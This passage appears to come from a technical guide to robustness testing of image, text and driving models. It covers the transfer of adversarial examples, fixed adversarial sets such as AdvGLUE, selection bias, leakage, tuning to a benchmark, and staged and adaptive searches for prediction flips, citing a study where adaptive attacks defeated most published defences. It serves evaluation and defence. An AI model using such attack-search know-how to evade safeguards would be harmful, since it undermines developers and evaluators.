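Suppose that moving an input in some direction flips the source model's prediction at a distance of 1.0 and the target's at 1.3. A change of length 1.1 flips only the source's prediction, while one of 1.4 flips both. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to have similar but not identical decision boundaries, so the transfer rate is usually above zero but below one.

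Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured these distances for three kinds of model on handwritten digits and on malware detection. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. On the digits, they also found an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image in which a change would fool a small neural network (the source). About 25 of these also fooled a deeper network (the target). Random changes built from such directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%. For a pair of convolutional networks, a type designed for images, the figures were 80% and 63%.

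These changes were large, with a length of 5. In the same study, moving a digit a distance of about 4 straight towards the nearest example of a different digit was enough to cross a simpler model's boundary. Smaller changes would probably transfer less often. Tramèr and colleagues also built a version of the digits dataset on which flips did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so flips found on one fragile model don't necessarily work on another.

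Stopping a search at the first flip saves queries, but the change it finds tends to lie just past the source model's boundary, where it is least likely to transfer to a model whose boundary is different. A tester who wants to reuse the flips should probably continue the search until the source model is confident in its new prediction, while checking that the larger change is still fair.

### Images made against one classifier

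In *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) use an image generator to alter a picture's style step by step, in the direction that raises the tested model's loss. After each step, three large pretrained models vote on whether the picture still shows the labelled object. The search takes at most 50 steps and keeps the last picture that passed the vote. Running it for one ImageNet model took almost 15 hours on a single graphics processor, which is a good reason to reuse the pictures.

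To measure transfer, they restyled CIFAR-10 pictures using the loss of one ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and tested eight other networks on them. The first ResNet's accuracy fell from 95.4% on the originals to 51.7% on the restyled pictures. A second ResNet, trained in the same way, fell from 94.7% to 56.1%. The other seven networks, which had various designs, scored between 60.5% and 66.0%, and their drops in accuracy were 63% to 77% as large as the first ResNet's. Much of the damage therefore transferred, although some of it may have occurred because the restyled pictures were harder for any model. A control set restyled without using a model's loss would have helped to separate these two effects.

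Saved flips can make a new version of a model look improved when it isn't. The second ResNet scored 4.4 points higher than the source on these pictures, although it was no better on the originals and its training included nothing to make it more robust. Someone who retrained a model to fix its known failures could see a gain of that size from retraining alone.

Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained against small worst-case changes to pixels. The table shows accuracy in per cent, calculated from the ratios they report.

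| Pictures | Ordinary network | Pixel-robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.4 | 85.7 |
| Made against the ordinary network | 55.1 | 82.2 |
| Made against the pixel-robust network | 59.5 | 56.7 |

Pictures made against the ordinary network hardly affected the pixel-robust one. A tester who reused only those pictures would conclude that the pixel-robust network was 27 points better, but a search on that network reduced its accuracy to 56.7%. Pictures from that search also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy nearly as much as the pictures made against it did. This suggests that a robust model is a better source of pictures to reuse, though one pair of networks is weak evidence.

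Zhang and colleagues also published two fixed sets, one made against ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and one against ViT, a transformer. Running a new model on both gives at least a rough indication of how much its score depends on which model the set was made against.

### AdvGLUE

The best-known fixed set of this kind for text is AdvGLUE, from *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021). It has 4,978 test items across five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Some items come from templates or human writers, but many come from automatic searches that swapped words, added typos or rearranged sentences. These searches targeted BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of several RoBERTa models.

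To be kept, an automatically found example had to fool all three source models, including the two that the search had not targeted. Word-level attacks could change no more than 15% of the words, and for sentence-level attacks, only the examples closest in meaning to their originals were kept. Five crowd workers then labelled each remaining example without help from the models. At least four had to agree, and the majority label had to match the original label.

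About 90% of the automatically found examples failed either the automatic filters or the human check. For example, TextFooler's success rate on film-review sentiment dropped from 95.4% to 9.0%. The paper's abstract attributes the rejections to changed meanings and misled annotators, but its own breakdown shows that the automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples, for poor transfer or too many changed words. Of the examples that reached the crowd workers, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed and another 20% to 30% because the correct answer had changed, so the human check still rejected roughly 50% to 70%.

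The table shows average scores in per cent for six models. Its BERT and RoBERTa models are separately trained versions of the source models.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

These scores don't estimate robust accuracy, because the set leaves out inputs on which the searches failed and is therefore much harder than a random sample. Each average also combines results for many features.

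### Selection bias against the source model

BERT scored below random guessing on all five AdvGLUE tasks. A model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score about the same as random guessing, so the lower scores suggest that the items were chosen for the errors this kind of model makes.

Such a choice can distort a comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 test items, and 40 of these failures are shared. If a tester keeps only the items the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 60%. Keeping only the second model's failures reverses the result, even though both models score 90% on the full set. A model closely related to the first, sharing 80 of its failures, would score 20% on the items the first model got wrong.

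*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is the clearest test of this bias. They filtered existing test sets instead of perturbing inputs, but the selection works in the same way. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the filter, after giving it a small amount of training on the task. They trained 64 simple classifiers on the filter's internal representation of the examples, removed every test item that at least 75% of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on what was left. They then ran fully trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining items. They used two natural language inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two datasets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

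Filtering with a stronger model generally left items that were harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the items left after filtering with the strongest model, and guessing would score about 33%. When scores are this close together, a few items can change a model's rank, and the order of the models varied from one filter to another.

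To isolate the bias, Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by its own base model. No model rose, and nearly all fell, most by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall. If filtering had only added noise to the ranking, some of the weaker models should have risen, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the bias against the model used for filtering.

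The filtering also left a higher proportion of items with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each test item, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full MNLI set but 73.2% on the items left by the strongest filter. The same mechanism explains this, because a good model's answer will often differ from the label when the label is wrong or the question is ambiguous.

The evidence is weaker for test sets that people write to fool a particular model. In ANLI, an inference dataset, crowd workers tried to write examples to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the next two. RoBERTa scored well below chance on the second and third rounds, where most other models were near chance and the largest DeBERTa models were above it. Phang and colleagues caution that only two of their models had served as sources for such datasets.

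The bias doesn't explain every low score. ELECTRA wasn't one of the models used to find AdvGLUE's flips. It did better than RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE but scored 8.5 points lower on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the flips expose weaknesses that several models share.

The simplest way to reduce this bias is to leave the source models out of the ranking, along with any model built from the same pretrained base as one of them. It also helps to use several unrelated sources and save the same number of flips from each. The tester can then score each model only on flips from sources outside its own family, and check whether each source gives the same ranking. If the rankings differ, the data don't support a single ranking.

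AdvGLUE requires every flip to fool all the source models. This reduces the influence of any one model but discards failures that only some models have, and the resulting set may also be unfair to all the source models. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models, but note that this takes more computation and would still select too many items with doubtful labels.

### How a fixed set ages

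Even a test set that nobody filtered with a model becomes less useful as models improve. Gupta and colleagues assembled 101 pairs of training and test sets from 177 language-processing papers published between 2020 and 2022. They trained 19 models of up to 13 billion parameters on the training sets. For 14 of the pairs with an out-of-domain test set, at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary test data and lost no more than three points on the out-of-domain data. A fairly small model was enough in most of these cases. They conclude that further work on these pairs is unlikely to teach us much about robustness.

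Challenge sets lost their value much less evenly. For each challenge set, the table shows the best score by any model that reached at least 85% on the ordinary test data, and how far that score was below the same model's ordinary score. The BoolQ scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Test set | Task | Best score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 3 | Inference | 49.6 | 42.5 |
| PAWS-QQP | Recognising paraphrases | 50.9 | 42.2 |
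| ANLI, round 1 | Inference | 66.0 | 26.1 |
| BoolQ contrast set | Reading comprehension | 79.3 | 9.9 |
| IMDB contrast set, edited reviews | Sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Breaking NLI | Inference | 97.9 | −6.7 |

For the models of 2023, Breaking NLI had become easier than the ordinary test data, while ANLI was still very hard several years after crowd workers wrote it to fool BERT and RoBERTa. Stronger models now probably score near-perfectly on more of the sets. A set can't distinguish between good models once they all score near-perfectly on it, although a search on those models may still find flips.

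**Leakage into training data.** Published test items can end up in later models' training data. With a perturbed set, this can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a model would get 80% of both the originals and the variants right if it had seen neither. If it has memorised answers to some of the originals and now gets 95% of them right, its accuracy is 15 points lower on the variants even though the feature has no effect. If it has memorised the variants as well, the test can miss a real dependence.

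AdvGLUE keeps 90% of its data hidden, and researchers have to upload their models to a server for testing. That protects the variants, but many of them are altered examples from GLUE's development sets, whose questions and answers are public. Since the changes preserve the label, a model that has memorised an original may recognise the variant and give the right answer, so new originals are safer than new variants of old ones.

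**Tuning to the set.** Developers can also fit a model to a fixed set without training on it, by choosing the version that scores best. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true flip rate of 10%, and a developer tests each on 500 inputs. The standard error is 1.3 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best version will show a flip rate of about 7.5% on average, but its expected rate on new inputs will still be 10%.

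Zhang and colleagues looked for signs that methods that do well on ImageNet-C, the fixed set of corrupted photographs, had overfitted to it. An ordinary ResNet scored 39.2% on ImageNet-C and 30.6% on pictures that their search generated against it. Training on both noisy and restyled pictures raised the ImageNet-C score to 52.6% but the score under search only to 31.1%. Another method, AugMix, raised both scores by more than eight points.

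They conclude that some of the methods had fitted the benchmark. That is plausible, but their search changes style, shape and colour, so it may test different features from ImageNet-C. New photographs with the same kinds of corruption would be a better check.

Training a model on a known list of changes may also do little to protect it against a search. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, trained a model that detects faulty code on extra copies of its training programs, altered without changing their behaviour. The strongest of three searches flipped 75.9% of the model's correct predictions, compared with 77.0% without the extra copies. Training against worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of names lowered the rate to 65.9%.

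The same gap between prepared tests and search appears with more recent language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report that adaptive testing defeated most of twelve published defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

A tester can check for both leakage and tuning by making a new set with the same rule but new originals and new values of the feature. If a model flips on 3% of the published name swaps but on 9% of new ones drawn from an equally varied list, the published set no longer gives a fair estimate for that model. The comparison works only if the new items are as difficult as the old ones, which the tester can check by running both sets on a model that predates the published set.

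## Deciding when a fixed set is enough

Whether a tester needs an adaptive search depends mostly on what they want to claim. Answering six questions is usually enough to decide, and it makes sense to take them in order because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

### Six questions about the claim

The tester should first decide whether the claim is about average or worst-case behaviour. A fixed set is the right tool for measuring an average, since a search that stops at the first flip doesn't produce one. Tan and colleagues note that an average-case test requires data on how often each variation occurs in real use, while a worst-case test requires only knowing which variations are possible. Without those frequencies, an average describes only the mixture of variations that the tester chose. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, gives every type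 of perturbation equal weight, so someone whose robots often have communication delays would need to weight the results differently.

If the tester can list every allowed change, a fixed set that contains all of S(x), such as all 300 substitute names, can support a worst-case claim without any search, provided the model is deterministic. When changes can be combined, the list is usually too long.

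Whether a fixed set is enough depends on how large an effect matters. If 14% of the allowed changes to an input flip the model's prediction, 20 random variants have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. If only 1% do, the chance is 18%. Twenty variants are therefore enough for a tester who cares only about inputs that many changes would flip, but not for one who cares about rare flips. Measuring an average flip rate of about 5% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,800 inputs with one variant each. It is best to choose the smallest effect of interest before running any tests, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss whatever they missed as unimportant.

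A fixed set is also more useful when there are several models to test, because it only has to be made once. All the models see the same inputs, so the tester can compare them pair by pair. A search may suit one model better than another. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six methods for making agents robust, which used 432 settings of one attack. The settings that worked best against one method were generally not the best against the others. A fair comparison by search may therefore require tuning the search separately for each model, which takes more work.

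If someone could have tuned a model to the fixed set, a good score may not carry over to new inputs. Brown and colleagues suggest three precautions. The evaluator can make a new test set for each round, require the developer to hand over the model, or give the developer unlabelled inputs and score the answers. The third is less suitable for perturbed sets, because a developer who sees originals and variants together can easily work out which feature is under test. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the US standards institute NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. An adaptive search gives partial protection because it generates new variants for each model, but a developer can still train a model against a well-known search method.

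Finally, the tester should consider how much harm a missed failure could do. An average is probably enough if a news story might end up in the wrong section, but not if a car might accelerate towards another vehicle. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* warns that averages can hide catastrophic failures, but that judging agents only by their worst result can be too conservative when less is at stake. It recommends *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. A fixed set is enough to calculate this. With 50 substitute names, for instance, a tester could calculate each name's flip rate over all the CVs and average the five highest.

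### Claims that a fixed set can and can't support

A fixed set is enough to show that a dependence exists, since this takes only one flip that persists across reruns and isn't due to an unfair edit or general instability. A fixed set can also show the direction of an effect, such as whether a screener outputs "yes" more often for one group of names. It can reveal large differences between models, which mostly held up in the studies that used both methods.

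A fixed set works well for measuring the effect of a training change, as long as nobody trained on it or used it to choose between versions of the model. The tester can use the same paired comparison as for a control search. If retraining removes 60 of a model's flips and adds 30 new ones, the result is 3.2 standard deviations from an even split, so the improvement on this feature is probably real.

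A fixed set can show that no allowed change flips the model's prediction only if it contains every allowed change. For the same reason, an incomplete set can't show that a model is safe against someone who chooses the change.

Searches have a similar weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on adversarial robustness, lists eight assumptions that the field relies on without checking. The top-ranked assumption is that a model is safe if it withstands a fixed collection of attacks. It ranks first because new attacks routinely defeat models that passed earlier collections.

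### Published guidance

Tan and colleagues propose a six-step framework called DOCTOR: define the requirements, turn each dimension into a distribution of perturbed examples, build the tests, run them and report the results, observe the system in use, and refine the requirements.

The main example is a hypothetical set of rules for software that marks students' work in Singapore, where many people don't speak English at home. When the software marks the content of an answer, its score shouldn't depend on grammar, answer length or the spelling of unimportant words. When it marks grammar, it should respond to grammatical errors but still ignore spelling. The rule writers must also make each dimension specific enough to test, for instance by replacing "gender" with "gender pronouns".

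Tan and colleagues recommend using the same measure for average-case tests, worst-case tests and ordinary test data, so the results are easy to compare. They want regulators' tests to be independent of developers and hidden from them, to make the results trustworthy and reduce overfitting. The effort should be proportional to the possible harm, with fewer dimensions and less consultation for low-risk uses.

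They describe the worst-case score as a valid lower bound on performance. That claim is too strong, because the true worst case may be lower unless the test tried every allowed change. They do acknowledge that generated text may not match what people write. For example, a program that imitates African American English may produce sentences that don't belong to that dialect.

Brown and colleagues ask evaluators to report performance under both random and worst-case perturbations. Random perturbations show how well a model performs on average under common problems such as sensor noise. Worst-case tests may expose weaknesses that random changes miss, so the researchers encourage them even when nobody is likely to manipulate the inputs. They recommend changing the real situation as well as the recorded data where possible. To test a speech recogniser, an evaluator could add noise to a recording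 or have someone repeat the phrase in a noisy room. The second test costs more, but its results are easier to relate to actual use.

The average is useful even when the worst case is the main concern. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, tested two sizes of the language model RoBERTa on at least 100 altered versions of each text at each level of change. With large changes, most attacks drove worst-case performance close to zero, which made models hard to compare, and average performance was more informative.

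Chen and colleagues also compared changes made by fixed rules with changes aimed at the words that most affected the model's confidence. The aimed changes did more damage on average, but the rule-based ones were better at finding the worst case, probably because aiming at a few important words left many combinations untried. A worst-case test can therefore use fixed rules. Their toolkit also labels each kind of change by who is likely to make it. It attributes synonyms and changed word endings to ordinary users, irrelevant sentences at the end of a text to attackers, and typos to either. These labels help with the first of the six questions because an attacker chooses the change and an ordinary user doesn't.

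### A staged test of vision models

A tester can combine methods in a *staged* design, starting with a broad test that needs few runs and using the results to decide where to run more tests. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to models for simulated driving, for a NASA test rover and for recognising large rocks on Mars.

Each test checks a rule, for example that the car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An expert supplies a tree of features that should make no difference to the rule. One branch runs from "vehicle in front" to its type and colour, and then to particular values such as "truck" and "green". The procedure works in rounds:

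1. Take 100 images on which the model obeys the rule.
2. For each broad feature, have an image editor make ten changed versions of every image, which gives 1,000 tests per feature.
3. Have a second AI model compare each failed version with its original and describe what changed. Group similar descriptions together.
4. Use the most common groups as finer features, and make new edits for each of them.

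The edits in each round don't depend on the tested model's responses, so every round resembles a small fixed set. Only the choice of which features to test next is adaptive.

On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. The driving model broke the rule about accelerating in 39.7% of the tests with a green vehicle, 11.3% with a blue one and 10.5% with a truck. The analysis also picked out teal, a colour that wasn't in the expert's tree.

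When Mozumder and colleagues grouped the descriptions of colour changes, blue covered 69% of the image pairs, perhaps only because the editor had painted many cars blue. In the second round, blue's failure rate was less than a third of green's. A tester who stopped after the first round could easily have blamed the wrong colour.

Broad tests can also miss a narrow problem. On the Mars images, general weather edits caused no failures, and most of them showed strong winds. When Mozumder and colleagues tested dust storms separately, 2.4% of the tests failed. If only one in 50 of the broad edits had shown a dust storm, 1,000 edits would have produced about 0.5 failures on average, so finding none would be unsurprising. They tested the finer weather features anyway, but a design that followed up only failures would have skipped them. For four driving rules, they did not test finer background changes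 after the broad edits caused no failures, and those changes might still cause some.

The finer features didn't fully explain the broad failures either. One rule forbids steering left from the leftmost lane. Changing the whole background made the model break this rule in about 90% of tests. Changing only the lighting did so in 29.1%, changing only the traffic-light poles in 26.7%, and changing both in 51.3%. Combinations can also cause fewer failures than their parts. Green trucks caused failures in 25.5% of tests, a lower rate than for green vehicles in general.

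Some of the failures may be unfair, because automatic checks found that only 93.4% of the edited images still met the rule's condition, such as having a vehicle ahead. If the other 6.6% all counted as failures, they could account for up to about 40% of the failures, although manual inspection of the lowest-scoring group suggested that the check was too strict. A control edit, such as repainting a car in its original colour, would have helped to show whether the editing itself caused failures. Background edits made with the same tool caused no failures on the rule that failed with green vehicles, which is some evidence that it didn't.

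The failure rates don't predict how often these models would fail in use. Green vehicles are much rarer on the road than in a test devoted to them, and the starting images for the driving tests came from an image generator.

### A budget for five models

Another staged design runs a fixed set on every input and then searches some of the inputs that the set didn't flip. Suppose a tester has five models and 1,000 inputs. Running 20 fixed variants of each input takes 100,000 runs, plus 5,000 for the originals. Searching every input with a budget of 200 queries each could take up to 1,000,000 runs. The staged design, with the search limited to 200 unflipped inputs per model, takes at most 300,000 runs, plus the originals.

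Suppose the fixed set flips 120 of the 1,000 inputs, or 12%, on one of the models. The tester draws 200 of the other 880 at random, and the search flips 30 of them, or 15%. Searching all 880 would probably have flipped about 15% of them too, so the estimated worst-case flip rate is at least

$$12\% + 0.88 \times 15\% = 25.2\%$$

It is "at least" because the search may have missed some flips. There is also sampling error. With a for the share flipped by the fixed set on n inputs, and q for the share flipped by the search on m of the rest, the standard error is approximately

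$$\sqrt{\frac{(1-q)^2\,a(1-a)}{n} + \frac{(1-a)^2\,q(1-q)}{m}}$$

which is 2.4 percentage points here and gives a 95% interval of about 20.5% to 29.9%. Most of the error comes from the second term, so searching 400 inputs instead of 200 would reduce it to 1.8 points.

The 200 inputs must be a random sample. If the tester picks the ones the model seemed least confident about, the search will probably find more flips, but the 15% will no longer apply to the other 680.

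The 30 flips need checking before they count. If each run had even a 0.1% chance of a stray answer, 200 queries per input would flip 18% of inputs, more than the search found. Rerunning each original and its changed version ten times takes only 600 runs. A control search on the same 200 inputs is also needed and would take up to 40,000 more.

If the search had flipped none of the 200, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of the rest it could flip. The rule applies because the inputs are a random sample, even though the queries aren't. A full search would then add at most about 1.3 percentage points to the 12%, so the fixed set would have been enough for most purposes.

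The tester can sometimes skip the adaptive search. If the requirement is a worst-case flip rate below 10%, a model that flips on 12% of the fixed set has already failed, assuming the flips are genuine and the margin exceeds the sampling error. A model that flips on only 3% still needs the search, which may find more flips. *Auto-ART* similarly warns that fast screening can let unsafe models through if it ranks them wrongly.

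### What to report

For readers to be able to interpret a flip rate, the tester's report should state:

- The allowed changes, including the rule or list that produced them, any filters, and how people or programs checked that they were fair. This can make a large difference. Human annotators working for Chen and colleagues judged only 20% to 31.5% of the altered texts from three attacks to be valid.
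- The sampling of inputs and variants, with the number of variants per input and the weight of each. For a fixed set, this includes its version and whether developers could have seen it.
- The search method, its starting points, and whether it used the model's probabilities or gradients. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* notes that earlier studies often don't report the attack settings or the range of settings they tried.
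- The query budget for each input, the number of inputs searched, and whether a larger budget found more flips.
- The stopping rule, both after a flip and after a run of failures, and how the average query count treats failed searches.
- The controls, with as many tries as the feature edits had, and the results of reruns. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times, because a system that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails on different tasks each time.
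- The average and worst-case figures, with their confidence intervals and the accuracy on the original inputs. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) calculates average and worst success from the same set of results, so reporting both takes no extra runs. The worst of 20 variants should carry that name, not "worst case". For the model in the budget example, the report could give the average flip rate, then say that at least one of 20 random variants flipped 12% of inputs, and that adding a search of up to 200 queries raised the estimate to 25.2%.
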